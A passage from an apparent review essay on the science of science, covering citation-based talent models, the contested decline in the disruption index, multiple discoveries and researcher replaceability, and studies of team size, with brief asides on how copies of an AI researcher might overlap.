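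Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that talent may not be needed to explain the data. He and a colleague had earlier used misprints repeated across reference lists to estimate that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. In his new model, 1,000 equally able scientists write 25 papers each. They copy citations at random, but are more likely to copy citations to authors who already have many. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers, compared with a chance of about 0.2% if success were purely random.

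The simulation shows that a record of repeated success does not prove ability. But all its papers appear at the same moment, whereas real scientists build up a reputation over decades. A scientist's best paper does not tend to come late, as it would if reputation explained most of the success by giving later papers an advantage. Simkin also reports that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, are among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians. Citations therefore track something that expert judges also value, even though most winners fall outside that group, including Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

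*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) also challenges the idea that Q stays constant. It fits a model in which the typical impact of a person's work can change during a career, and this model still reproduces the Q model's predictions about differences between scientists. There is good evidence that scientists differ persistently, but weak evidence about why.

### Measuring whether a paper breaks with the past

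A citation count cannot distinguish a paper that opened a new line of work from one that usefully extended an old one. The disruption index is an attempt to do so. It sorts later papers into those that cite a given paper but none of its references (Ni), those that cite both (Nj), and those that cite only the references (Nk):

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

Suppose six later papers cite paper A but none of its references, two cite both A and some of its references, and twelve cite only the references. Then D = (6 − 2)/20 = 0.2. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both A and its references, to 1, when every later paper cites A and none cites its references.

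The meaning of a high score is less clear. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), who use the index to look for multiples in *Is Science Inevitable?*, argue that it measures whether a paper has displaced its own most-cited reference. Watson and Crick's double helix, for example, displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken triple helix. But the review of two hundred small studies would also score well, because later authors cite it and skip its sources. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes this argument by Jens Newig and colleagues, who add that authors can raise their scores by leaving out earlier work or giving an old idea a new name.

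The index does especially badly on simultaneous discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out that if two papers report the same breakthrough and later papers always cite both, a single citation from one to the other can change the citing paper's score from 1 to −1. They also found that, once they controlled for citation counts, the index did not significantly predict which papers had won Nobel Prizes.

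### The disputed decline in disruption

The index became famous in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* in Nature. They calculated scores for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) puts the reported fall in scores between 1945 and 2010 at around 90%. The fall seemed to show that a much larger scientific workforce was producing much less original work.

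In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues traced most of the fall to faulty records. If paper A's reference list is missing from the database, Nj and Nk both become zero, all eight papers that cite A count towards Ni, and A's score jumps from 0.2 to 1. The data contained about 970,000 papers with a score of exactly 1, which a bug in the plotting software had hidden from the original charts. Holst and colleagues checked the originals of 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references, and found that 93 had them. Such errors are more common for older papers, so better record-keeping alone would make science look less disruptive over time.

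Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' database was faulty. About a fifth of the works they could classify in it were not research, and it included 26 Dr. Seuss books. Web of Science, the original study's database, held 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, and its reference records were correct for 45 of those 48. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' own statistical correction to the original data, they still found a significant decline in disruptiveness, of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010.

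They describe the corrected decline of 0.082 as large because it is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But Nobel-winning papers average only 0.131 on a scale that goes up to 1, so the comparison may reflect how the index scores papers more than the size of the decline. The uncorrected decline was far larger, with the average score in the social sciences falling from about 0.54 to 0.04. The index probably still declines after the correction, but by much less than in the result that made headlines.

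Nature published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, it now says that data artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, but the university still maintains that almost the entire decline disappears. Curry and Waltman wrote in September that the exchange had not settled the debate, and blamed part of the trouble on Web of Science, whose owners do not let researchers share the data. In *Meta Morsels 3* in October, Curry (2026) saw signs of a possible compromise.

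Two other problems would remain even with perfect records. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that growing numbers of papers and longer reference lists push scores towards zero. If paper A had cited more sources, and 32 papers instead of 12 had cited only those sources, its score would have been 0.1 instead of 0.2, even if nobody's view of A had changed. The patent data also left out references to patents from before 1976, so patents from the early 1980s seemed to have few predecessors. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980. The German news site heise, in *"Measurement error"*, reported that including the older patents cuts the 1980 average from 0.39 to 0.09.

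A real decline would still be hard to interpret. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, he and his co-authors believe that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a growing literature. If the number of papers grew tenfold and the number of breakthroughs stayed the same, that share would fall by 90%. As with estimates of λ, we could not tell from the totals whether the extra researchers had added almost nothing or breakthroughs had become harder to make.

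### Very large fields

Johan Chu and James Evans's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) raises a more direct problem for the idea that a bigger community always discovers more. It analyzes 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field publishes more papers, its citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well known, and the list of most-cited papers changes less. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to become highly cited, and the few that did tended to get there quickly instead of slowly gathering readers.

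Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Researchers who cannot read everything rely on well-known papers and interpret new work in terms of established ideas. New ideas also arrive so fast that none gets enough attention to catch on.

Unlike the learners in Henrich's model, researchers in a crowded field often can't see whom to copy, so a better idea may exist without spreading. This counts against a version of the accumulation model based only on the number of researchers. A version that also includes how well they share results can explain it, but implies that adding researchers to an overcrowded field achieves little until people find a better way to sort through the output.

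AI researchers may be less vulnerable, because they can read far more papers than a person can. But a million agents that all use the same ranking to decide what to read would probably concentrate on the same few results.

The finding has limits. Fields usually grow over time, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from other changes over the same decades. Part of the evidence relies on the disruption index and is subject to the same faults. Researchers also often cite a famous paper out of courtesy while taking their ideas from newer work, so a stable list of most-cited papers does not necessarily mean that a field has stopped progressing.

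### Credit and replaceability

Well-known scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which Merton named the "Matthew effect" in 1968. It affects nearly every measure discussed so far. A famous author's papers attract more citations, which raises the author's Q and makes later work appear to depend on that author. Simkin's simulation suggests the effect could be large, but nobody can tell from citations alone how much of an author's lead it explains.

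Even if citations measured contributions perfectly, they would not show whether someone else could have made them. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling were also working on the structure of DNA in 1953. Li and colleagues argue that science would still have advanced if Franklin and Gosling's framework had become dominant instead of Watson and Crick's. Later biologists would then have cited Franklin and Gosling thousands of times, and a study like that of Bornmann and colleagues would have found the same dependence on giants, though the giants would have been different people. The Coles' suggestion that physics could manage with fewer physicists has the same weakness, because they did not know who else could have done the work that people used.

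## Simultaneous discovery: would someone else have found it?

A multiple is a discovery that two or more people made independently, so unlike a citation count, it shows that someone else could have made the discovery. A long list of multiples therefore supports the distributed accumulation model, but how strongly depends on how many discoveries are missing from the list.

### The lists

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, published in 1922 by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gives the telephone as a well-known example, since Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents at almost the same time. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inborn ability hardly changes from one century to the next, so invention must speed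 up because people have more to build on; once people had boats and steam engines, for example, somebody was going to build a steamboat.

Merton named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had arrived at this theory independently. His 1961 study covered 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five and 11 had six or more.

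Merton also thought that most singletons, discoveries with only one known discoverer, would have become multiples if the other people working on them had not heard the news. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, one of Merton's arguments was that scientists worry so much about being first, but they could be worrying too much. The case of Henry Cavendish, recounted by the University of Turku, is better evidence. Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other people made them again, though not always quickly. He had found what we now call Ohm's law by 1781, but Georg Ohm did not publish it until 1827.

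The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compiled the largest of the historical lists. According to Li and colleagues, it contains 1,434 multiples from 1350 to 1990 and took a decade of manual searching.

### What the shape of the lists can reveal

Price, who also proposed the square-root rule, suggested in 1963 that multiples might be a matter of chance. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples. On average, no one would touch 368 of the apples, one man would reach for each of another 368, and two or more would reach for each of the remaining 264. This is the Poisson distribution with an average of one discoverer per idea (μ = 1), and its 264 multiples happen to equal Merton's total.

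Simonton found that Poisson curves with low averages (μ) fitted other lists too, and argued that chance explained multiples better than either genius or the spirit of the age. In every list, pairs are by far the most common multiples. If discoveries were close to inevitable, μ would be high. With μ = 5, for example, discoveries with five discoverers would be twice as common as those with two.

In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that when one scientist publishes a discovery, others working on it usually hear about it and stop. Pairs would then be the most common multiples even if twenty people had been close to the answer. Brannigan and Wanner argued that a curve in which each discovery makes a repeat of it less likely fitted the data better.

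Simonton replied in 1986 with six computer simulations. They added complications such as news of successes and failures, a limited stock of ideas, and ideas of unequal difficulty. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but they differed in how many ideas nobody ever found.

Merton's list shows how serious this problem is. The table compares the list with Price's curve and with the earlier formula for ideas of mixed difficulty, using k = 0.5 and an average number of discoverers set to match the list.

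| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Poisson, μ = 1 | Mixed difficulty, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 169 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 60 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 22 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | not recorded | 368 | about 530 |
| 0 | not recorded | 368 | about 2,500 |

The Poisson curve fits the small multiples well but predicts only one with six or more discoverers, where Merton had eleven. The mixed curve fits those better, which suggests that some discoveries were much riper than others. But it implies that nobody found about 2,500 of the ideas, compared with 368 under the Poisson curve. With k = 0.1 the fit is about as good, and the number of unfound ideas rises to about 13,000. We therefore can't tell from a list of multiples whether science finds most of what there is to find or only a small part of it.

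The lists are even weaker evidence about talent. If ten brilliant scientists each have a 5% chance of making a discovery and 500 ordinary ones each have a 0.1% chance, the average number of discoverers is one, and the distribution is almost the same as if all 510 were equally able. Yet the ten brilliant scientists make half of the discoveries. We'd expect a Poisson distribution from many small independent chances, whether or not those chances are equal, so Simonton's good fit was not evidence against genius.

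### How many people does it take to replace Kelvin?

Merton held that one genius is equivalent to an array of other scientists. If so, a genius should take part in many multiples, which are discoveries made independently by two or more scientists. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who took part in at least 32 multiples. It took 30 other people to match his contributions to them.

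This is one of the few attempts to estimate how many other people it takes to match a genius. But the thirty include only people who succeeded, and Merton himself had warned that nobody counts those who fail. If a hundred people had tried for each success, it would have taken about 3,200 attempts to reproduce Kelvin's share of the 32 discoveries.

The calculation also leaves out the discoveries that only Kelvin made, where he would have been hardest to replace. Anyone who makes many discoveries will be involved in many multiples. If 40% of all discoveries were multiples, an ordinary mix of 80 discoveries would include 32. Kelvin's record shows that he was very productive, but not that his discoveries were any harder or easier to replace than other people's.

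Merton gave another reason why one Kelvin might be worth more than thirty specialists. He thought a set of ideas takes shape sooner when one person or group holds most of it than when it is scattered among many. Other scientists had anticipated much of what Freud wrote, but psychologists didn't pay attention to the ideas as a whole until Freud made them do so. An accumulation theorist could answer that this is a communication problem, which better search and summaries might solve. For a company with many AI researchers, it would mean that some of them should work on combining other agents' results.

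### Multiples in 12,564 breakthrough papers

Li and colleagues tried to replace the handmade lists with citation data. From over 40 million journal articles, they selected 12,564 published between 1900 and 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a disruption index above 0.2. They grouped papers that shared the same most-cited reference. They interpret the index to mean that two papers that displace the same reference must have solved the same problem. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in very different ways.

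The sizes of these groups had a longer tail than a Poisson distribution, with far more large groups than chance would produce. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's list, in Simonton's, and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures. They concluded that Merton's mathematics was wrong, but that he was right to call discoveries inevitable.

The grouping rule is too loose to support that conclusion. The papers must share a reference, but they don't have to appear at about the same time, have different authors, or reach the same result. Scott Kirkpatrick and his co-authors published simulated annealing, an optimization method, in 1983, and their most-cited reference was a 1953 paper on simulating molecules. Another paper could displace the same reference with a new method in chemistry, and the two would count as a multiple.

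To check that such papers address the same problem, Li and colleagues compared the subject labels of disruptive papers with those of their most-cited references. At least one label matched in 62% of cases, compared with 1.5% for papers with random labels. But most papers cite work in their own field, so ordinary papers would have been a fairer comparison. The labels are also broad ("Molecular Biology" is one), yet 38% of the papers shared none with the work they had supposedly displaced.

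The long tail could also come from the way people cite. A few papers are so famous that many later papers will have one of them as their most-cited reference. Famous references would then have large groups and obscure ones small groups, even if no two papers in a group had made the same discovery. But this can't explain the tail in Merton's list, which did not come from citations, so the departure from Poisson is probably real.

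A long tail is odd evidence for inevitability, though. It suggests that some discoveries are much more likely to be made than others, and in the table above that variation raises the number of ideas nobody finds. The number of multiples in the study is also modest. The chart of the distribution includes 624 that Li and colleagues identified in the citation data with the help of a language model. If these came from the 12,564 papers and involved two or three papers each, they would account for only 10 to 15% of those papers, and most of the breakthroughs would be singletons.

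### Checking the pairs by hand

Kim and colleagues looked for multiples differently, by training a model on citations between papers in the American Physical Society's journals. The model gave each paper a position based on the later work that cited it, directly or through other papers, so two papers that later physicists used in the same way ended up close together. The researchers then picked out the 18,417 pairs of papers that were each other's nearest neighbours and came from the same year, and checked some of them.

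The study examined the 80 non-review papers with more than 300 citations and reports that 64 of them, or 80%, were simultaneous discoveries. But in 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one discovery over several publications, which isn't evidence that anyone else would have made it. Only 34 papers, about 43% of the 80, were independent multiples in Merton's sense.

If that proportion held for all the pairs, roughly 5% of the papers in the database would be part of an independent multiple. The true figure is probably different, because Kim and colleagues checked only famous papers, and famous problems attract more rivals. They also counted a case as independent only if the authors mentioned the other paper, so they may have missed some multiples.

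On 11 November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, now called the J/ψ meson. Richter's team had collided electrons with positrons, and Ting's had fired protons at a metal target. Their results appeared in the same issue of *Physical Review Letters*. The duplication was useful because each experiment confirmed the other by a different method.

### What happens to the second discoverer

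Protein structures offer a cleaner test of independence. In *Scooped!* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank to find races between teams working on the same protein. Teams deposit a structure before they publish, and the archive keeps it confidential for a time. A second team that deposits its structure before the first one becomes public cannot have copied from the archive.

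Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race were about 2.5% less likely to publish than the winners, were about 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and received about 20% fewer citations. The structural biologists they surveyed expected being scooped to have a larger effect than it did.

Most teams that lose the race to solve a protein structure still publish, so the field's published record should contain most of the simultaneous discoveries in which rival teams finished a structure. It will not include teams that heard about a rival earlier and gave up. Protein structures are also unusually likely to be found by another team if the first one doesn't find them. Everybody in the field knows which proteins lack a structure and can recognise a solution, so rival teams are bound to converge on the important ones. By contrast, hardly anybody before Darwin knew there was a theory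 of natural selection to look for.

The management scholar Michaël Bikard uses multiples to study what happens after a discovery. *Idea Twins* (2020) describes how to find them by looking for papers that later authors often cite side by side. Because these twins report the same discovery, any difference in their reception must come from something else. *Made in Academia* (2018) compared twins from universities and companies, and found that inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university's paper in their patents. So even if either team could have made the discovery, it can still matter which one did. The result also supports Merton's point that a second discovery helps an idea get noticed, since the company's paper reached inventors who might have missed the university's.

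### Was it the same discovery, and was it independent?

Defining discoveries broadly can make simultaneous discovery seem more common. Calculus counts as a simultaneous discovery, but Newton came to it from astronomy and Leibniz from infinitesimals, and their notation and methods differed. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes Thomas Kuhn's opinion that several people rapidly produced the pieces from which others soon built the theory of energy conservation, and that nobody really discovered it simultaneously. If Kuhn was right, the case still supports the accumulation model, but it doesn't show that any one of those people could have replaced another.

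Theorems are better evidence because mathematicians state them exactly. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions. Both men's work appeared after their deaths, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713. Historians who looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow proved roughly equivalent versions of a founding theorem of computational complexity at about the same time in the early 1970s.

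Most co-discoverers are not fully isolated from each other. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson, who both proved that every finite division ring is commutative, were at the same institution at the time. Watson and Crick had seen X-ray data from Franklin's laboratory before they built their model of DNA. Counting such cases as independent exaggerates how likely someone without those connections would have been to make the discovery.

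Many multiples also depend on what Whitty calls an "unlocking idea". In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently proved important results about gaps between prime numbers. Both built on a breakthrough that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had made in 2005, after almost twenty years without progress. Around 2003, at least three people or teams independently proved a theorem about algebraic structures called Moufang loops, and all the proofs relied on a 70-page classification from 1987.

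An accumulation theorist would expect this, since shared knowledge is supposed to make discoveries ready to be found. But a defender of the insight model can accept every one of these multiples and ask who found the unlocking idea. Perhaps Zhang and Maynard could each have replaced the other, while Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, who made the 2005 breakthrough, would have been much harder to replace. To settle the matter, we would have to know whether unlocking ideas are multiples less often than the results that follow from them, which the lists do not record.

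### How long would the next person have taken?

*Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, mentions critics' complaint that the theory of multiples does not account for singletons, discoveries made only once. This is a serious gap, because most discoveries seem to be singletons. An essay reposted on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) estimates that only 2 to 3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous. For inventions, it reports Clancy's estimate of an 8% chance of reinvention within a decade, and a figure of 0.02% a year, or about 0.2% a decade, from lawsuits between 1998 and 2014 over who invented something first.

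The two estimates for inventions differ by a factor of about forty. The lower one counts only rivals who ended up in a patent dispute, so it misses anyone who gave up or never filed. Both include many very specific inventions that perhaps no one else wanted.

Low rates like these don't show that the original discoverers were hard to replace, even though they seem to favour the insight model. A multiple happens only if a second person makes the discovery before hearing about the first. Suppose that rivals have a constant chance of making a discovery each month, and that 2.5% of discoveries become multiples. The average wait for the next discoverer would then have been about 40 years if news takes a year to reach the rivals, but just over three years if it takes a month. As preprints and email spread news faster, multiples should become rarer even if discoverers become no harder to replace.

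When a discovery is forgotten and later made again, we can sometimes measure how long the second discovery took. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved the O'Nan–Scott theorem in group theory in 1979, but most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870. Mathematicians had probably overlooked it because they had little use for it until they were close to classifying the finite simple groups. Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane in 1619, and three other people did so again between 1887 and 1907. These waits were long partly because nobody was looking, so they are a poor guide to important problems, which rivals are usually already working on.

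Even short delays can matter for a field as a whole, because they can add up. If each discovery depends on the one before it and takes three years longer than it would have with a better researcher, the tenth arrives thirty years late, even though all ten were certain to be made eventually. So it can make sense to pay a great deal for a better researcher even if nearly all discoveries are inevitable.

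### Replaceable people and repeated work

If many people could have made each discovery, a field can easily do without any one researcher. The same overlap reduces the benefit of adding researchers, because they will often find what somebody else was about to find.

As far as duplication is concerned, the parallel exponent λ at a field's current size is the share of its discoveries that only one researcher makes (singletons). Suppose that a field of independent researchers loses 1% of its members at random. It loses 1% of its singletons but keeps nearly all of its multiples, because another discoverer remains. If 60% of its discoveries are singletons, it loses about 0.6% of its discoveries. Adding 1% more researchers to the same pool of ideas increases discoveries by about 0.6%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.6.

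If 2 to 3% of discoveries are multiples, λ would be about 0.97. Price's curve for Merton's list gives 0.58, and the mixed curve with k = 0.5 gives 0.67. These figures apply only to small changes in the workforce, because λ falls as duplication grows. Even for small changes, 0.97 is probably too high, because rivals who gave up when they heard the news left no record, and they would soon have made some of the discoveries that now appear to be singletons.

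Copies of one AI system would probably overlap more than people do. Whitty suggests that multiple discoveries become rarer in mathematics when a proof needs "big machinery", such as the classification of finite simple groups, because only a small circle of people can use it and they coordinate their work. If one copy can use such machinery, so can all the others, and they'll need some other way to avoid repeating each other. Overlap already happens in practice, as with the concurrent proofs about fluid equations in 2026, discussed later.

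Copies can share results much faster than people can, which would reduce repeated work. How much that helps depends on the problem. If solving it takes a lucky idea, each copy may have the same small chance of having one at any moment. In that case, a hundred copies that stop at the first success finish a hundred times sooner than one copy alone and use about as much total working time. If the problem instead takes a long series of steps that must be done in order, and every copy works through the same steps, a hundred copies use a hundred times as much working time and finish no sooner.

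## Team studies: what larger groups do well and badly

Human researchers avoid some repeated work by forming teams and dividing up the work. Databases record team size for tens of millions of papers. If the distributed accumulation model is right, larger teams should do better work, at least when their members know different things. But people choose collaborators to suit the problem, so differences between the work of large and small teams may come from the problems they take on.

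### The rise of teams

*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) found that teams had been replacing solo authors in nearly every field. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000, although few of them need large laboratories or equipment.

Wuchty and colleagues also compared citations to team and solo work, using 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. Team work typically received more citations, and the gap widened over time. In some fields, solo authors once produced most of the exceptionally influential papers, but by the end of the period teams did.

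This is evidence against a simple picture of the lone genius, but weaker evidence that adding people is worthwhile. If a paper by four authors gets twice as many citations as a solo paper, it gets only half as many per author. A larger team also has more colleagues who will hear about the paper and cite it. And a reader cannot tell from the citations whether one member of the team had the important idea.

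### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, one of the three authors, had already proposed a reason for the trend in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005). He starts from the fact that one generation can leave its machines to the next but not its skills, so every new inventor has to learn those skills from scratch. As knowledge grows, inventors must either study longer or specialize more narrowly, and narrow specialists need partners.

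In his model, knowledge is a circle. Each inventor learns an arc of it, and each idea needs expertise across an arc of random length. Suppose an inventor can cover 80% of the circle and ideas are equally likely to need any length of arc. Then 20% of ideas need a partner, and the average team has 1.2 people. If knowledge becomes twice as deep everywhere and the inventor learns the same total amount, the inventor's arc shrinks to 40% of the circle. Then 60% of ideas need at least one partner, and the average team grows to 1.8 people.

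Jones tested the model on American patents, after finding the ages of 55,000 inventors. Inventors' age at first patent, his stand-in for how long their education took, rose by 0.6 years per decade. Team size rose by 17% per decade, and his measure of specialization, based on how rarely inventors switch fields between patents, rose by 6% per decade.

These trends could have other causes. Cheaper travel and email make collaboration easier, for example, and people may start inventing later because it takes longer to find a job. But the differences Jones (2009) found between fields are harder to explain that way. As the model predicts, teams were larger and inventors more specialized in fields where patents drew on more earlier knowledge, while the age at first patent hardly varied between fields.

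His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original inspiration and worked out the design with Stan Mazor, but neither of them knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who could. The story fits both models of discovery, since the invention needed several people but at least one of them was nearly irreplaceable.

AI systems largely escape this burden. A developer trains a model once, on much of the published literature, and every copy starts with the same knowledge. In Jones's model, each copy would cover most of the circle, so it would rarely need a partner to supply missing expertise. Groups of identical copies therefore seem likely to gain less from working together than human teams, which gain a great deal by combining specialists. The copies could still divide the labour and check each other's work.

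That inference has limits. Published papers leave out much of what people know about running experiments, and a model may fail to connect a result it has read to the problem it is working on. Agents that run their own experiments will also learn different things, which will give them a reason to consult each other.

### Does the stronger or the weaker member matter more?

If a team needs every member's contribution, a weak member can hold back a strong one. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, measured how much this happens in 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They followed people across their solo and joint work to estimate a personal citation score for each, and then looked for the kind of average that best predicted a team's result:

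team impact = β × ((a₁^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ)/n)^(1/ρ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the members' scores, and β is the general advantage of working in a team of that size. The exponent ρ determines which members' scores count most. The table shows what different averages give for two people with scores of 10 and 2, leaving out β.

| How the scores combine | Team of 10 and 2 | Stronger member improves to 11 | Weaker member improves to 3 |
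|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best counts | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Ordinary average (ρ = 1) | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Harmonic average (ρ = −1) | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Only the weakest counts | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that team members' individual impact usually combined as roughly a harmonic average, which gives more weight to the weaker member. Teams had a substantial advantage over individuals, but it shrank as the gap between members grew. In the example, teamwork would have to triple the pair's impact to match what the stronger person achieves alone. Consistent with this, researchers in every field tend to team up with people whose records resemble their own.

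Within a team, the best member doesn't seem to determine the result, as the individual insight model might lead us to expect. But the finding doesn't favour larger teams either, since a strong researcher can't make up for weak colleagues by recruiting more of them. Part of the pattern may also arise because eminent scientists keep their best ideas for eminent collaborators and give students the safer projects. In that case, the weaker member will seem to limit the team even when the real limit is the project.

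### Large teams develop, small teams disrupt

The studies so far judged teams by how often their papers were cited. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) instead used the disruption index, which is high when later work cites a paper without also citing that paper's references. They call papers with low scores "developing".

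One of their examples is a 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues, who cooled a gas of sodium atoms until it formed a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which the atoms share a single quantum state. The work earned Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, but later authors nearly always cite it together with the papers it built on. Per Bak's paper on self-organized criticality, a theory of how systems like sandpiles drift towards the point of avalanche, received about as many citations, but most later authors cite it without citing its references.

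Nature published the final version of the study in 2019. According to the project's website, *Small Teams Disrupt*, it covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The evidence on software is weaker than that total suggests. In the 2017 version, a software project counts as citing another if one of its core members copied the other's code, and only about 27,000 of the 16 million projects have such a link.

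As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention than those of large teams, which built on recent successes and were cited quickly. Successful work by small teams often became the starting point for later work by large ones.

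These percentages describe changes in rank. Most papers have disruption scores very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others. In a regression on the scores themselves, each additional author lowered a paper's score by 0.00027, on a scale from −1 to 1.

### People choose their teams

Petersen and colleagues criticize a comparison between Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which had two authors and cited six works, and the 2001 paper on the human genome, which had more than 200 authors and cited 452. The DNA paper scores 0.96 for disruption and the genome paper scores −0.017. But the two teams were doing different jobs, and two people could never have sequenced the human genome.

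Wu and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing each scientist's papers with other papers by the same scientist. In this comparison, each additional author lowered the score by 0.00018, about two-thirds of the effect across all scientists. When they also controlled for topic, using the words in each title and abstract, the effect was 0.00017. So unconventional people's preference for working alone doesn't fully explain the pattern. But the same person can write up a speculative idea alone and recruit nine colleagues for a big experiment, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their topic control may miss such differences between projects.

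Another of their results suggests that team size itself may not be the cause. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were as likely as large ones to develop existing ideas. Perhaps reviewers choose cautious proposals, or teams that have promised a funder particular results feel obliged to deliver them.

The patent result also depends on who chose the references. Disruption falls as teams grow if it is measured with the references that inventors supplied, but rises if it is measured with those that patent examiners added. Wu and colleagues made the reasonable choice to use only the inventors' references, on the grounds that examiners list competing inventions instead of the ones an inventor built on.

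### The reanalyses

Petersen and colleagues reanalyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the year, the number of citations and the length of the reference list. Disruption then rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they consider noise.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted only the first five years of citations, which is too short a time for small teams' work because it is slower to attract citations. They ran the same kind of regression twice on 676,831 papers from 2005. Larger teams looked more disruptive after five years and less disruptive after twenty. This answers Petersen and colleagues' objection about the direction of the effect, but not their objection about its size.

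*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) reopened the argument with a study of 47 million papers. It attributed the original result to reference lists, because larger teams cite more sources and long reference lists tend to lower a paper's disruption score. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, thirty years or without limit.

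The deletions may have overcorrected. A solo author who cites ten works probably includes the paper's most important predecessor. If a team cites thirty and the researchers keep a random ten, there is a two-in-three chance that they delete the most important one. The team's paper will then seem to have broken with the past because the reference to what it built on is missing. Huang and Xie call the exercise a diagnostic and do not claim it shows cause and effect.

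They also proposed a new measure, 1D, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They then tested how often 1D and the standard index rank a recognized breakthrough above an ordinary paper. Across six lists of breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers, 1D did so 94 to 98% of the time and the standard index 26 to 79% of the time.

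Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, using the sodium paper as their main example. That paper scores −0.55 on the standard index, consistent with its having extended an earlier experiment with rubidium, but +0.61 on 1D. Of 107 Nobel papers that score negative on the standard index, 106 score positive on 1D.

A famous paper almost always gets a high 1D score, because most of its references have far fewer citations than it does. Suppose that 100 papers cite a study and only 40 cite one of its references. Even if all 40 also cite the study, its score against that reference is (60 − 40)/100, or +0.2. This effect would help 1D pick out prizewinners even if they were not disruptive. It could also explain part of the rise in 1D scores with team size, because Wuchty and colleagues had found that larger teams get more citations.

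Lin, Yang and Wu then compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Teams were still more likely than solo authors to write strongly developing papers, especially teams of ten or more. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing work, but it leaves open whether small teams disrupt, because the comparison covered only the bottom 5% of scores. Large teams might be overrepresented at both ends of the scale, as Nobel papers are.

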